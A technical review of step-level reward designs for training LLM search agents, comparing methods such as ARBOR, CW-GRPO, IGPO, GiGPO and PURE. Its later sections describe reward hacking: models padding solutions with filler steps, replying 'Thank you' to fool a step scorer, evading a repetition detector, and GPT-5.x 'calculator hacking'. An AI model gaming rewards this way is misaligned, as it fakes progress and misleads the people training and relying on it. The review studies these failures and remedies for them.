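For each group, the judge compares pairs of attempts on two of the criteria. A win counts as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a loss as 0. ARBOR averages each attempt's scores and subtracts the group's mean. It then cuts negative values to a quarter, multiplies by 0.1 and adds the result to the F1 reward. Every token in an attempt gets the same reward, so the reward reflects how the agent searched but doesn't assign credit to particular steps.

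In a group with only C and D, C wins every comparison and the two rewards become +0.05 and −0.0125. As with a small retrieval bonus, GRPO turns this difference into advantages of +1 and −1. When all outcomes in a group are equal, the judge alone determines the update, so its small weight limits its influence only when outcomes differ.

The table shows how often all rewards in a group were equal and the trained agents' average accuracy on four multi-hop question sets. Qwen3-Plus also judged whether the answers were correct.

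| Model | Tied groups, F1 only | Tied groups, with criteria | Accuracy, GRPO | Accuracy, criteria used once | Accuracy, ARBOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | 44.5% | 30.4% | 55.6% | 58.6% | 59.6% |
| 8B | 40.7% | 23.4% | 56.9% | 58.5% | 61.1% |
| 14B | 48.0% | 32.5% | 60.8% | 60.1% | 62.8% |

ARBOR broke the tie in about a third of the tied groups for the 4B and 14B models and 42% for the 8B model, most often when every attempt was wrong. Discarding tied groups, as DAPO does, gave lower accuracy than ARBOR at every model size. But ARBOR also changes the rewards in groups that weren't tied, and the study doesn't separate the two effects. In the experiments by Huang and colleagues, a retrieval reward helped mostly in the groups that weren't tied.

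Using one model to write criteria, compare attempts and grade answers could have inflated the gains. When a different model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, regraded the answers as a check, the gains over GRPO were 3.6, 4.0 and 1.9 points, almost the same as before. Exact match rose by 1.5 to 2.0 points. However, the test sets contain only 725 questions in total, so each average has a standard error of about 1.7 points.

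### CW-GRPO: dividing credit without adding any

Wang, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing LLM-based Search Agents via Contribution Weighted Group Relative Policy Optimization*, worry that training directly on a judge's scores makes the agent learn the judge's errors. Their method, CW-GRPO, lets the judge decide only how a successful attempt's credit is divided among its searches. The judge gives a search *p* = 1 if it found new, relevant evidence and the agent's reasoning was sound, and *p* = 0 otherwise. If the attempt has advantage *A* and made *m* searches, search *t* gets

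*A* × *m* × e^(α*p*ₜ) / (sum of e^(α*p*) over all *m* searches)

where α controls how unequal the division is. Suppose an attempt with an advantage of +1 made two good searches and one useless one. With α = 1, the good searches get +1.27 each and the useless one +0.47. They still average +1, and the answer gets +1 as usual.

In a failed attempt, every search gets an equal share of the penalty. Wang and colleagues argue that a sensible search may fail because the collection lacks the document, in which case no step is clearly at fault. Sharing the penalty equally protects the agent from some wrong judgments, but it penalizes C's good searches as much as D's useless ones. Tied groups also provide no training signal, because there is no credit to divide. And if a right answer follows a single useless search, that search gets full credit regardless of the judge's score.

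Wang and colleagues tested the method on 400 questions that a 72B model had answered wrongly, and told the agents not to answer from memory. Exact match rose from 29.9% with GRPO to 31.4% for an 8B model, and from 21.0% to 22.3% for a 1.7B model. The gains of 5.0% and 6.3% that they report are relative. MT-PPO, an earlier method that rewards steps directly, reached 22.2% with the smaller model. Differences this small on 400 questions could easily be due to chance.

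### The four attempts rescored

The table compares three of the rewards above with the scores a perfect judge would give if it checked whether each search found relevant new evidence and whether the answer is grounded in what the agent read. For this comparison, the judges used in those three rewards also make no mistakes. The SmartSearch column uses 0.1 per query and leaves out the format reward.

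| Attempt | Relevance of searches | Grounding of answer | PPR, per search | SmartSearch, whole attempt | CW-GRPO, per search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: finds both articles, answers correctly | 1, 1 | 1 | +1, +1 | 1 | +1, +1 |
| B: finds the first, guesses correctly | 1 | 0 | +1 | 1 | +1 |
| C: finds both, misreads the second | 1, 1 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0.2 | −1, −1 |
| D: sends a useless query twice | 0, 0 | 0 | −1, −1 | 0 | −1, −1 |

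The relevance check gives A credit for its first search, which a check for the answer's text would not. The grounding check makes a bigger difference. It fails B's correct guess, while a reward based on the reference answer gives that guess full credit. It also attributes C's mistake to its reading rather than its searches.

PPR, SmartSearch and CW-GRPO lack this benefit because their judges score only rounds that contain a search, and B's guess and C's misreading both come after the last search. VERITAS does check that final reasoning, but B could pass its tests by mentioning the film's article and writing down the guess before answering.

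PPR can still discourage guessing indirectly. Suppose again that guessing works 90% of the time and looking up the director works 80% of the time, so an outcome reward favors guessing. Under PPR, a second search that the judge fully approves earns 0.8 on average and the answer earns the same, totaling 1.6, compared with 0.9 for guessing. But a needless third search would add another 0.8 if the judge approved it. Xu and colleagues allowed only two or three rounds per question in training, which limits how far an agent can exploit this.

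### Cost and agreement with people

A judge has to read every attempt in training, so most teams used a large model to train a smaller judge. Claude 3.7 Sonnet labeled 27,000 examples to train and test the VERITAS judge, because calling Claude throughout training would have been too slow and expensive. Wen and colleagues found that using their 32B teacher model instead of the 3B judge took nearly five times as long per question and improved F1 by less than one point. ARBOR calls a commercial model throughout training, but it compares only some pairs of attempts because comparing every pair among eight would take 28 calls per criterion.

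Four of the teams checked their judges against other labels.

| Judge | Labels | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| PPR | About 2,000 attempts, scored by two large models with some human correction | 61.3% |
| SmartSearch | Human labels for the queries in 100 attempts | Over 80% |
| VERITAS | One author's labels for 100 examples | 91% |
| CW-GRPO | The team's own labels for 97 search rounds | 95% |

The tasks differ, so these figures can't be used to rank the judges. CW-GRPO's figure may be too high because the team refined the judge's criteria while calibrating the judge against human labels. PPR's figure is surprisingly low. About half the labels were "good", so random guessing would match about 50% of them, and the same 8B model matched 59.0% before it was trained as a judge. The labels come from splitting a continuous score at its average, which makes many cases borderline and probably explains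 part of the disagreement. ARBOR reports no comparison with human labels.

Guo's formula for random labeling errors gives a rough estimate that training with a judge that is wrong 20% of the time keeps 36% of the benefit of perfect step labels, and training with one that is wrong 39% of the time keeps about 5%. If PPR's judge is that inaccurate, most of PPR's improvement probably came from something other than the judge's ability to tell good searches from bad ones.

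## Comparisons that run several reward schemes in the same code

Many of the leads claimed for step rewards are over scores copied from other teams' papers, which can be based on a different measure. IGPO's main results, for example, put its average of 60.2 beside 47.2 for GiGPO. Wang and colleagues scored their own agent by F1 but copied GiGPO's scores, and six of the seven copied scores match figures that *Information Gain-based Rollout Policy Optimization* lists as exact match, a stricter measure. A few teams have avoided this problem by training several methods on the same questions with the same search engine. Step rewards have done much less well in these comparisons, although the results also depend heavily on settings unrelated to the reward.

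### Four methods in five settings

Zhao and colleagues implemented four methods in one codebase: an outcome reward alone, GiGPO, IGPO and Tree-GRPO. Each agent made one training pass over 9,000 questions from HotpotQA, 2WikiMultihopQA and MuSiQue, with eight attempts per question and at most four searches per attempt. The test used 4,125 questions from those three datasets plus Bamboogle and the single-hop PopQA, and each agent answered every test question four times.

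The comparison covers three models and two formats for search requests. In the JSON format, the model writes a structured request of a kind that Qwen's instruction-tuned models can already produce. In the tag format, it puts the query between two markers, as Search-R1 does. The base model couldn't write valid JSON reliably, so that combination was left out, leaving five settings. The table gives average exact match.

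| Model and format | Outcome only | GiGPO | IGPO | Tree-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B, JSON | 49.5% | 47.2% | 49.1% | 44.6% |
| Qwen3 8B, tags | 42.4% | 45.4% | 42.9% | 44.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B instruct, JSON | 45.2% | 44.6% | 33.8% | 41.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B instruct, tags | 39.6% | 41.2% | 38.1% | 41.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B base, tags | 45.5% | 43.5% | 29.7% | 40.5% |

Outcome-only training came first in three of the five settings, but GiGPO was more consistent, and both averaged 44.4% overall. IGPO nearly tied for first when Qwen3 used the JSON format (49.12% against 49.49%) but was almost 16 points behind with the base model.

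The request format mattered more than most differences between methods. Switching from tags to JSON raised the outcome-only agent's score by 7.1 points with Qwen3 and 5.6 with the Qwen2.5 instruct model. With Qwen3, it also moved outcome-only training from last place to first.

Each setting has one score, so nobody knows how much these figures would change if the training were repeated. The learning rate also varied between methods because Zhao and colleagues adjusted it to keep training from collapsing.

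### Completing the document collection

The 2018 copy of Wikipedia lacked 295,331 gold documents for the three training sets. Zhao and colleagues added them, and the scores above come from this completed collection. They also trained Qwen3 with the original collection, once on all the questions and once on only those whose gold documents were present. The table shows how these agents did when all were tested with the completed collection.

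| Method | Original collection, all questions | Original collection, answerable questions only | Completed collection, all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome only | 43.7% | 46.1% | 49.5% |
| GiGPO | 44.1% | 45.8% | 47.2% |
| IGPO | 43.7% | 47.9% | 49.1% |
| Tree-GRPO | 42.6% | 44.9% | 44.6% |

Training with the completed collection raised scores by 2 to 6 points. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the collection matters more than the choice of method. That is true for the outcome-only and IGPO agents, which gained more than the 4.9 points separating the best method from the worst, but not for the other two, which gained less.

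The middle column shows that dropping more than a third of the training questions improved every agent, by 1.7 to 4.2 points. Questions without gold documents therefore probably hurt training, which fits the suspicion that they reward guessing. Once those questions were removed, the choice of training collection made little difference.

The collection used for testing has an even larger effect. The outcome-only agent trained with the completed collection scored 49.5% when tested with that collection and 39.9% when tested with the original. When both training and testing used the original, outcome-only training ranked third instead of first, but all four methods scored within 1.1 points of each other, so that ranking means little. Most published experiments on these question sets use the original collection, where a real difference between methods would be hard to see.

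### How each method changed the searches

Zhao and colleagues also tested the other three Qwen3 agents on the 2,000 questions they used to compare the outcome-trained agent's queries with the untrained model's. The untrained model's figures are in brackets.

| Method | Exact match | Searches per question | Gold documents found per query | Results that repeated earlier ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
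| Outcome only | 64.0% | 2.0 | 37.2% (41.7%) | 4.2% (7.9%) |
| GiGPO | 63.5% | 1.7 | 49.6% (40.0%) | 10.5% (7.6%) |
| IGPO | 66.1% | 3.0 | 43.1% (43.6%) | 40.2% (36.0%) |
| Tree-GRPO | 59.5% | 2.1 | 39.8% (42.6%) | 26.5% (8.7%) |

Only GiGPO made individual queries better at finding evidence. IGPO's agent searched the most and repeated itself the most, but it also had the highest accuracy on these questions. Its repetition doesn't seem to come from bad query writing, since the untrained model repeated itself nearly as much when given the same histories. The agent kept searching when there was little left to find. Tree-GRPO's agent, however, wrote queries that were far more repetitive than the untrained model's.

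Zhao and colleagues trace these habits to how each method assigns credit. GiGPO discounts rewards for delay, so a step scores higher the closer it is to a right answer. With a discount of 0.9 per step, say, the first query scores 0.9 if the right answer comes in the next step and 0.73 if it comes three steps later. All attempts at a question start from the same state, so GiGPO can always compare their first queries, and this comparison favors stopping early. IGPO gives every search its own reward. When an attempt fails and earns little or nothing for its answer, the search rewards dominate the update, and Zhao and colleagues think this pushes the agent to keep searching.

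The explanation for GiGPO fits the rest of the evidence. Its agents averaged 1.6 or 1.7 searches in all five settings, and only 1.4 when allowed 32. The explanation for IGPO is less convincing. Doubling the training batch, with nothing else changed, halved its Qwen3 agent's searches to 1.5 per question, and its base-model agent made exactly one. In a separate reproduction of IGPO for *Information Gain-based Rollout Policy Optimization*, the agent searched about as often as one trained with Tree-GRPO. IGPO subtracts the mean gain of the group, so whether it rewards extra searches depends on the other gains in the group, and we shouldn't expect it to produce a single search habit. Zhao and colleagues didn't test either explanation by changing the discount or the search rewards.

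### Search budgets and batch sizes

They varied the number of searches allowed. The table gives Qwen3's average exact-match score in the JSON format, with the same search limit in training and testing.

| Searches allowed | Outcome only | GiGPO | IGPO | Tree-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 49.5% | 47.2% | 49.1% | 44.6% |
| 8 | 44.3% | 43.4% | 45.2% | 44.7% |
| 16 | 37.9% | 45.0% | 42.2% | 42.7% |
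| 32 | 43.3% | 42.3% | 44.9% | 44.3% |

This table considerably weakens the case for outcome-only training, which came first only when the limit was four searches. With the three higher limits it came third, last and third, and IGPO beat it each time. Raising the limit also lowered most scores, which Zhao and colleagues attribute to unstable training. They point out that these questions rarely need more than eight searches, so we can't tell from this experiment what would happen on questions that do.

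Batch size also affected the ranking. Training splits each batch of questions into groups of 16 and updates the model after each group, so in a large batch the later updates use attempts from an outdated version of the model. With Qwen3 and the JSON format, outcome-only training came first at all five batch sizes from 32 to 512. IGPO nearly tied with it only at 32 and was 3.5 points behind at 64. With the Qwen2.5 instruct model and tags, Tree-GRPO was narrowly first at 32 but last at 64, 6.7 points behind outcome-only training.

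Repeating the training questions could hurt some methods' scores. Zhao and colleagues trained the same Qwen2.5 model on about 700 batches of 64 questions, either as one pass through 45,000 questions or as several passes through a smaller set. The outcome-only agent scored 43.3% after the single pass and 46.3% after five passes through 9,000 questions, while IGPO's agent scored 38.6% and 14.6%.

### Why IGPO did better in its own paper

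Wang and colleagues found that IGPO beat GRPO by 8.3 points with the Qwen2.5 7B instruct model. Zhao and colleagues started from the same model and found that IGPO lost to GRPO by 11.4 points with the JSON format and by 1.5 points with tags. The two experiments differ in several ways.

| Difference | Wang and colleagues | Zhao and colleagues | Effect tested? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search engine | Live Google search | Fixed Wikipedia collection | No |
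| Limit per attempt | 10 turns | 4 searches | Yes, with Qwen3 |
| Test score | F1 | Exact match | No |
| Reward for the outcome-only agent | F1 | Exact match | No |
| Attempts per question | 16 | 8 | Barely |
| Updates per batch | 1 | 2 | Larger numbers only |

The limit on searches probably explains part of the disagreement. With Qwen3, IGPO went from 0.4 points behind outcome-only training to 0.9 to 4.3 points ahead when agents could make eight or more searches. Training on attempts generated by an earlier version of the model may also matter, since IGPO's score with Qwen3 fell by five points when updates per batch increased from two to four.

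The scoring favored outcome-only training in one experiment but not the other. In Zhao and colleagues' code, the outcome-only agent trained on exact match, which was also the test measure, while IGPO's agent trained on the more lenient F1. Wang and colleagues used F1 to train and test both agents. Nobody has rerun either comparison with the other measure, but the difference in scoring seems too small to account for a loss of 11 points.

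Zhao and colleagues suggest that IGPO fails with weaker models because their probabilities are a poor guide to what a search contributed. This could explain why IGPO did so badly with the base model, but not why the same instruct model lost 11.4 points in one format and only 1.5 in the other. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, the smaller 3B model gained twice as much as the 7B model.

The reproduction in *Information Gain-based Rollout Policy Optimization* falls between the two. It used a fixed collection, with at most four turns and five attempts per question, and scored answers by exact match. With the 7B instruct model, IGPO averaged 41.7% over seven question sets, compared with 38.4% for outcome-only training and 42.8% for GiGPO. But the last two figures come from the GiGPO paper, so only the IGPO agent was trained in this code. Raising the number of attempts from five to six increased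 a 3B IGPO agent's average on multi-hop questions from 28.1% to 30.4%, but without an outcome-only agent for comparison, we can't tell whether more attempts help IGPO in particular.

The same team got more out of the answer-likelihood gain by using it to choose which attempts to continue. Their 3B agent averaged 35.5% when attempts branched at random and 35.8% when the gain also served as a step reward. When the gain decided where to branch and the reward stayed on whole attempts, the average was 39.9%. (All but the middle figure come from a method that also uses the model's probability of the right answer to score attempts it cuts short.)

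Zhao and colleagues ran about 100 experiments but couldn't afford to repeat them with live web search, which is the biggest untested difference from their setup. Their largest model has 8 billion parameters, so their results may not hold for much larger models either.

### When stable training explains the gain

Wu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Negative Advantage Is a Double-Edged Sword*, also compared reward schemes using the same training data and search engine. They trained Qwen2.5 7B for up to 205 steps and measured average F1 over seven question sets. Two of them also worked on the study by Zhao and colleagues, so the two studies aren't fully independent.

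| Method | Average F1 | Training collapsed |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome only | 49.2 | At step 58 |
| StepSearch | 48.4 | No |
| GiGPO | 47.8 | No |
| MT-GRPO | 50.6 | No |
| Tree-GRPO | 52.5 | At step 147 |
| Outcome only, with the opening marker supplied | 52.6 | No |
| LLD | 54.7 | No |
| CalibAdv | 56.7 | No |

MT-GRPO compares several actions taken from the same point, and its rewards include one for retrieving the answer. Like Tree-GRPO, it beat ordinary outcome-only training. But the outcome-only agent's training collapsed, and its score comes from the last version saved before that, after little more than a quarter of the planned training.

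Wu and colleagues fixed much of this with a small change. Every attempt begins its reasoning with the same marker, so training raises the marker's probability in good attempts and lowers it in bad ones. They put the marker in the prompt, where training doesn't affect it. The outcome-only agent then completed its training and matched Tree-GRPO. LLD, which keeps training from making successful attempts less likely, did better still without any step reward. Much of the apparent benefit of step rewards in this comparison could therefore come from avoiding collapse.

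CalibAdv, the team's own method, does use information about steps. It collects the documents retrieved in successful attempts, and when a search in a failed attempt found the same documents, it reduces the penalty on that search. In the film example, C's two searches would go from −1 to 0 because A found the same articles, while D's would stay at −1. The method needs no labels, but it does nothing if every attempt fails. Using a large language model, DeepSeek-V3.2, to judge the steps instead gave the same average F1 but took much more computation.

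Wu and colleagues also tried halving the penalty on every search, good or bad, in a failed attempt. This scored 55.1, so identifying the good searches added only about 1.6 points.

### Spreading credit or placing it

Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) asked in *Coverage, Not Targeting* whether credit has to reach the right steps or just enough steps. In their main experiment, an agent handled simulated customer-service tasks, such as exchanging an order, and a program checked the shop's database at the end. The agent has to look up the customer, the order and the replacement before it can change anything, which takes five to eight tool calls in all. Only the change shows up in the database, so in 98% of attempts a single step accounted for all the measurable progress.

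They trained copies of Qwen3 14B on the same attempts for one update and repeated this up to five times. The copies differed only in their reward and in which steps got the credit.

| Reward | Steps credited | Required database changes made |
|---|---|---|
| No training | None | 52.2% |
| Right or wrong | All | 48.4% |
| Share of changes made | All | 56.3% |
| Share of changes made | Those that made progress | 51.0% |
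| Share of changes made | Random ones | 51.3% |

Partial credit for the outcome helped when every step received it. Concentrating the same credit on the steps that made progress removed the benefit, and concentrating it on randomly chosen steps did no worse. The poor result for the right-or-wrong reward comes from one update on 48 attempts, so it doesn't contradict the many agents that improved with that reward over hundreds of updates.

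Zhou and colleagues explain this by the fraction of necessary steps that a check can verify. In the shop, that fraction is between 1/8 and 1/5, so crediting a single step leaves most of the chain without credit, wherever that step falls. In a simulation where each step depended on the earlier ones, placing credit on particular steps beat spreading it only when the fraction exceeded about 0.8.

A larger experiment, with a different 8B model and benchmark, supports this account. Over 20 repetitions with the same total credit, the success rate was 4.8 points lower when crediting one step than when crediting every step, and 1.7 points lower when crediting about three. Crediting every tool call did about as well as crediting every step.

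The question about film F requires two searches. Checking for the answer's text verifies only the second, for a ratio of 1/2, while gold-document labels verify both, for a ratio of 1. If this account is right, assigning credit to the exact step that earned it should be worthwhile for gold documents but not for the answer's text.

The shuffled-credit results of Huang and colleagues support only half of this. Placing credit on the right queries beat shuffling it by 2.1 points of F1 for gold passages, but by 3.1 for the answer's text. This is probably because their agents kept the ordinary outcome advantage on every token and received the step credit on top, so every necessary step still got some credit. IGPO also spreads credit, by adding later rewards to earlier steps, and when Zhou and colleagues tried a similar sum, it did about as well as crediting every step. The danger Zhou and colleagues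 identify is therefore greatest for methods that replace the shared outcome credit with rewards for a few visible successes.

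## How agents earn step rewards without making progress

An agent can also learn to collect step rewards without getting better at the task, which is a form of reward hacking. During training, its step scores rise while its share of right answers stays flat or falls. Repetitive searching alone doesn't prove reward hacking, because agents trained only on outcomes also send duplicate queries, as Wang and colleagues found when they counted search faults. The clearest measurements come from mathematical reasoning, where researchers tracked both step scores and right answers.

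### Filler steps in mathematics

In *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems, giving it 5 points for a right answer plus up to 1 point for each step, as scored by a process reward model. To train this kind of reward model, the team had another model continue sample solutions eight times from each step, and counted the step as correct if any continuation reached the right answer. A step that adds nothing will often pass this test, because later steps can still reach the right answer.

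The model learned to pad its solutions. When asked for the tenth term of a sequence, it wrote short steps such as "Understand pattern" and "Solve", which scored above 0.9. It then produced an emoji and single words such as "ready" and "nothing", which scored between 0.12 and 0.20. Thirty-four filler steps at 0.15 each earn more than a correct answer. The whole solution earned 146.42.

| Reward | Accuracy on the MATH test |
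|---|---|
| No training | 24.9% |
| Right answers only | 30.6% |
| Plus step scores, after one pass through the data | 11.2% |
| Plus normalized step scores, after two passes | 29.7% |
| Plus normalized step scores, after five passes | 12.4% |
| Plus step scores with Clip | 30.3% |
| Plus step scores with Delta | 30.7% |
| Plus step scores with both | 31.4% |

Normalizing the scores with DeepSeekMath's method delayed the damage but didn't prevent it. Gao and colleagues also tried subtracting a fixed amount for each step and, separately, dividing the total by the number of steps. In tests on correct solutions with added repetition, both methods sometimes scored the padded version above the original.

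Clip and Delta are two remedies for agents earning step rewards without making progress. Clip subtracts a threshold from each step's score and sets any positive result to zero, so a step above the threshold earns nothing and a step below it receives a negative reward. Delta subtracts the next step's score from each step's score. When training adds up the rewards from a step onward, the later scores cancel, so extra steps add nothing to the total. The best version beat training with rewards for correct answers alone by less than a point, so the remedies mostly prevented step rewards from doing harm.

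Clip also creates a new incentive to write shorter solutions. If no step can earn more than zero, each extra step is another chance to lose points. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a step reward with the same property, the logarithm of the probability that the step is correct. Three steps that are each 90% likely to be correct earn −0.32 in total, while one such step earns −0.11. A search agent trained on scores like these could earn a higher total reward by stopping early.

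### Scoring a solution by its worst step

In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) attribute this problem to adding up step scores. They trained a process reward model on the human step labels that OpenAI collected for *Let's Verify Step by Step*. It scored steps well by the standards of the time, with the best average result on a test of finding the first error in a solution. But when they used the sum of its scores to train a 7B mathematics model, training collapsed at training step 25. By step 80, the mathematics model's average on five tests had fallen to about 30%, from 39.5% before training.

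One solution from this training had three planning steps followed by six calculation steps, some of them wrong. Adding up the scores made the planning steps more likely and the wrong calculations less likely, so the model learned to plan without solving anything.

PURE addresses this by using the minimum step score instead of the sum. Every step up to the worst one gets the worst step's score, and later steps get zero. Extra good steps can't raise the minimum, so padding no longer increases the reward. Training with step scores alone averaged 49.3% across five tests, compared with 48.3% for rewarding only right answers. Using both, with reference answers for only a tenth of the problems, averaged 53.3%. Nearly all of the gain from combining them came from one small test, AMC23, where the score rose from 60.0% to 82.5%. On the other four tests, the average was about 46% with both rewards and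 45% with either one.

Using the minimum only delayed the gaming. Around step 270, step scores rose while the share of right answers dropped sharply, and something similar happened in every run that used step scores alone. The model had learned to reply "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing. The scorer's input doesn't show whether more steps follow, so it gave these harmless openings high scores. Cheng and colleagues noticed because they tracked the share of right answers, though they didn't train on it. Adding reference answers for a tenth of the problems prevented this.

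In another version, they compared each step's score with the average step score of other solutions. This penalized solutions with more steps, and the model learned to write its whole solution as one step. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) cites other studies in which models either add many correct but needless steps or use very few.

For search, taking the minimum also favors agents that search less, because the more searches a question needs, the more likely it is that one of them will fail. Suppose a useful search scores 1 and a useless one scores 0. An agent that makes one useless search and then finds both articles gets 0, the same as attempt D, which found nothing. Attempt B gets a perfect score because it made one useful search and then guessed.

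### What search agents have done

Fewer studies document gaming by search agents, and most give less detail. *SAGE* (2025) trained a model to rewrite search queries and rewarded it for how well the results were ranked. Most original queries already worked well, so the model earned high rewards by copying them. *SAGE* now deducts a fixed amount when the new query is identical to the old one, but changing a single word would avoid the deduction. The invented search results under StepSearch's keyword score were more serious.

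OpenAI found a related behavior in its released models. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan et al.) describes "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its browser to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had searched for something. It first appeared in GPT-5.1. An automated grader found it in about 11 per 100,000 ChatGPT responses from GPT-5.2 and 35 per 100,000 from GPT-5.4. Williams and colleagues classify it as reward hacking. Rewarding browser use could produce this behavior, but so could a judge that gives higher scores to answers that look researched.

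An agent might also learn to restate its search results in whatever way a judge scores highly. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* warns that rewarding plausible steps can teach a model to sound correct while becoming less reliable. The evidence from search agents is weak, because accuracy in the suspected VERITAS case was no lower than with outcome-only training.

Step rewards don't always cause padding. Huang and colleagues gave no credit for repeated finds, and their agent made 2.55 searches per question, compared with 2.45 for the outcome-only agent. The number of questions on which it found none of the evidence fell from 616 to 551 out of 1,200. The agent trained with IGPO searched heavily and repetitively but had the highest accuracy in one of the tests by Zhao and colleagues, so its searching was wasteful but not clearly gaming the reward.

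### How many idle searches outweigh a right answer

Suppose a correct answer earns 1 and each search that returns a relevant document earns 0.1. An idle search, which returns only relevant documents the agent has already seen, also earns 0.1. Attempt A makes two useful searches and answers correctly, so it earns 1.2. Attempt C makes the same two searches but answers incorrectly, so it earns 0.2. Adding ten idle searches would raise C's reward to 1.2, the same as A's, and an eleventh would raise it to 1.3.

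An agent with 60 tool calls can do this easily, but one limited to four searches can't, which may be why experiments on short questions report so little gaming. The agent with 60 calls can also idle and still answer correctly, since A could add eleven idle searches of its own and earn 2.3. Each idle search adds as much expected reward as a ten-percentage-point rise in the chance of a right answer.

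When every attempt in a group fails, one idle search is enough to give an attempt a positive advantage. If a group contains a failed attempt, C, and a copy of C with one extra idle search, their rewards might be 0.2 and 0.3. Normalizing those rewards within the group gives advantages of −1 and +1, and a smaller bonus for the extra search would give the same advantages.

The table shows three remedies. The cap limits the total bonus to 0.3 per attempt, the novelty condition rewards each document only once, and the gate grants the bonus only if the answer's reward is above zero.

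| Attempt | No remedy | Cap | Novelty | Gate | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| A plus 11 idle searches | 2.3 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 2.3 | 1.2 |
| B | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| C plus 11 idle searches | 1.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With the cap, a right answer always scores higher than a wrong one, but C still earns a reward for its first idle search. The cap also stops rewarding useful searches after the third, which is a problem if a question needs six documents. The novelty condition completely removes the reward for idle searches. However, it requires a reliable way to recognize both relevance and repetition, and it gives no reward for checking a fact in a source the agent has already found. If the trainer accepts any page on the topic as relevant, the agent can keep earning rewards by finding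 new pages that don't help.

The gate stops wrong attempts from earning anything through idle searches, but it doesn't prevent padding in right ones. Like the outcome reward, it also rewards B's guess and treats C's good searches the same as D's useless ones. With all three remedies, GRPO gives A +1.08, B +0.91, and C and D −1.00 each. With the novelty condition alone, C gets −0.80 and D gets −1.18. The gate also removes the bonus from every group in which all attempts fail.

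### LexiHorizon's gated bonus

Nong, Wen and Liu (2026), in *LEXIHORIZON*, used a gate and a cap together to train a 9B agent on live web search. They wanted the agent to keep trying new wordings, because their search engine often missed a page when the query used the wrong name for something. A judge model grades the answer from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25, and the agent earns 0.9 times the grade. The bonus is

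bonus = answer reward × min(0.005 × number of tool calls, 0.15)

The bonus stops growing after 30 calls. A fully correct answer earns 0.945 after 10 calls and 1.035 after 30 or more, while a wrong answer earns no bonus however many calls the agent makes. Each detected repetition reduces the reward by 0.05, up to a total of 0.5.

The trained agent did better than its starting model on all three test sets. On XBench, for example, accuracy rose from 51.1% to 59.8%. But Nong and colleagues didn't compare it with an agent trained without the bonus, and they changed how the agent manages its context. With the same bonus, the agent averaged 54.9 calls when old search results were removed from its context and 29.5 when they were kept. The bonus stops at 30 calls, so it can't directly explain the calls beyond that.

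This design also trains the agent to search more on questions it already answers reliably, where extra searches are least useful. Suppose four attempts all answer correctly, after 5, 10, 15 and 20 calls, with no penalties. Their rewards differ only by the bonus, and normalization gives them advantages of −1.34, −0.45, +0.45 and +1.34, so training favors the attempts with more calls.

*SAAS* uses a gate to discourage searching instead, penalizing searches only in fully correct attempts, so a failed attempt isn't penalized for searching widely. When a question requires searching, *SAAS* takes the fewest searches in any correct attempt as the number needed and treats any beyond that as redundant. A lucky guess can set this number too low. B answered correctly after one search, so A's second search would count as redundant, although A needed it to find the answer.

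*Fathom-DeepResearch* (2025) does nearly the opposite of LexiHorizon. GPT-4.1 labels each tool call, and the reward penalizes redundant calls even when the answer is right. Wrong attempts get credit for new and useful exploration, up to a cap. This reward would distinguish C from D, but it depends on GPT-4.1 labeling real exploration correctly.

### Penalizing repetition

StepSearch added its repetition penalty after agents kept sending queries to confirm what they had already found. These queries used up the search budget and made hallucinations worse. The penalty counts repeated documents, so rewording a query doesn't avoid it. But the agent doesn't control which documents the search engine returns, so a useful search can lose most of its reward.

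A penalty can also teach the agent to do less, as PiCA's did without a step reward to offset it. Models can learn to evade a repetition detector, too. Cheng and colleagues doubled the weight of the step scores in one run, and at training step 361 some long, highly repetitive solutions began to pass the answer check. Training collapsed within five updates. The team tried using a program to detect repeated text and give such solutions zero reward, but the model learned to repeat itself in ways the program missed.

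### Fading the reward out

A trainer can reduce a step reward within each attempt or over the course of training. ReZero, which Lin and colleagues describe in their survey, reduces it within each attempt. It rewards an agent for trying again, but each retry earns a fixed fraction of what the previous one earned. If the fraction is one half, the retries earn 1, 0.5, 0.25 and so on, and their total stays below 2. However, the agent still earns rewards for retries that find nothing.

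Fading the reward over training could teach an agent to search and then remove the incentive before the agent learns to exploit it. DeSA does something similar, but it removes its search reward all at once. Its agent kept its good habits after the change, though it may not keep them on questions where guessing works better than searching. It is also hard to know when to fade the reward. PURE's step scores were useful until about step 270, and PURE detected the change only because it was checking answers.

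### Honest searches that find nothing

An agent looking for a director's birthplace might reasonably search a film festival's website and find nothing. Another agent might repeat an earlier query to use up its budget. Neither search returns new evidence, so a reward based only on the results scores them the same. But the first agent had reason to expect that its search might find something, while repeating a query in a fixed collection can't return anything new. On the live web, even an exact repeat can be sensible, such as when a page fails to load.

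A reward can work without distinguishing idle from exploratory searches every time, as long as it treats them differently on average. Suppose a new relevant document earns 0.1 and a search that finds nothing earns zero. Idle searches then always earn zero, while an exploratory search that works one time in five averages 0.02, so training should favor exploring. With a penalty of 0.05 for finding nothing, the same exploratory search averages −0.02, and the agent does better by not trying it. Exploring then has a positive average reward only if it works more than one time in three.

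Withholding rewards from fruitless searches may be better than penalizing them, but this is hard when searches are scored against each other. Huang and colleagues compare each search with others at the same point, so a search that finds nothing gets negative credit whenever the other attempts do better. This penalty is fair if the agent could have written a better query, but not if the other attempts were lucky.

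A judge model could instead rate each query before seeing its results, so the festival search would get credit for being a sensible idea, whatever it found. But the judge would have to rely partly on the agent's stated reason for searching, and an agent can learn to write convincing reasons for pointless searches too.

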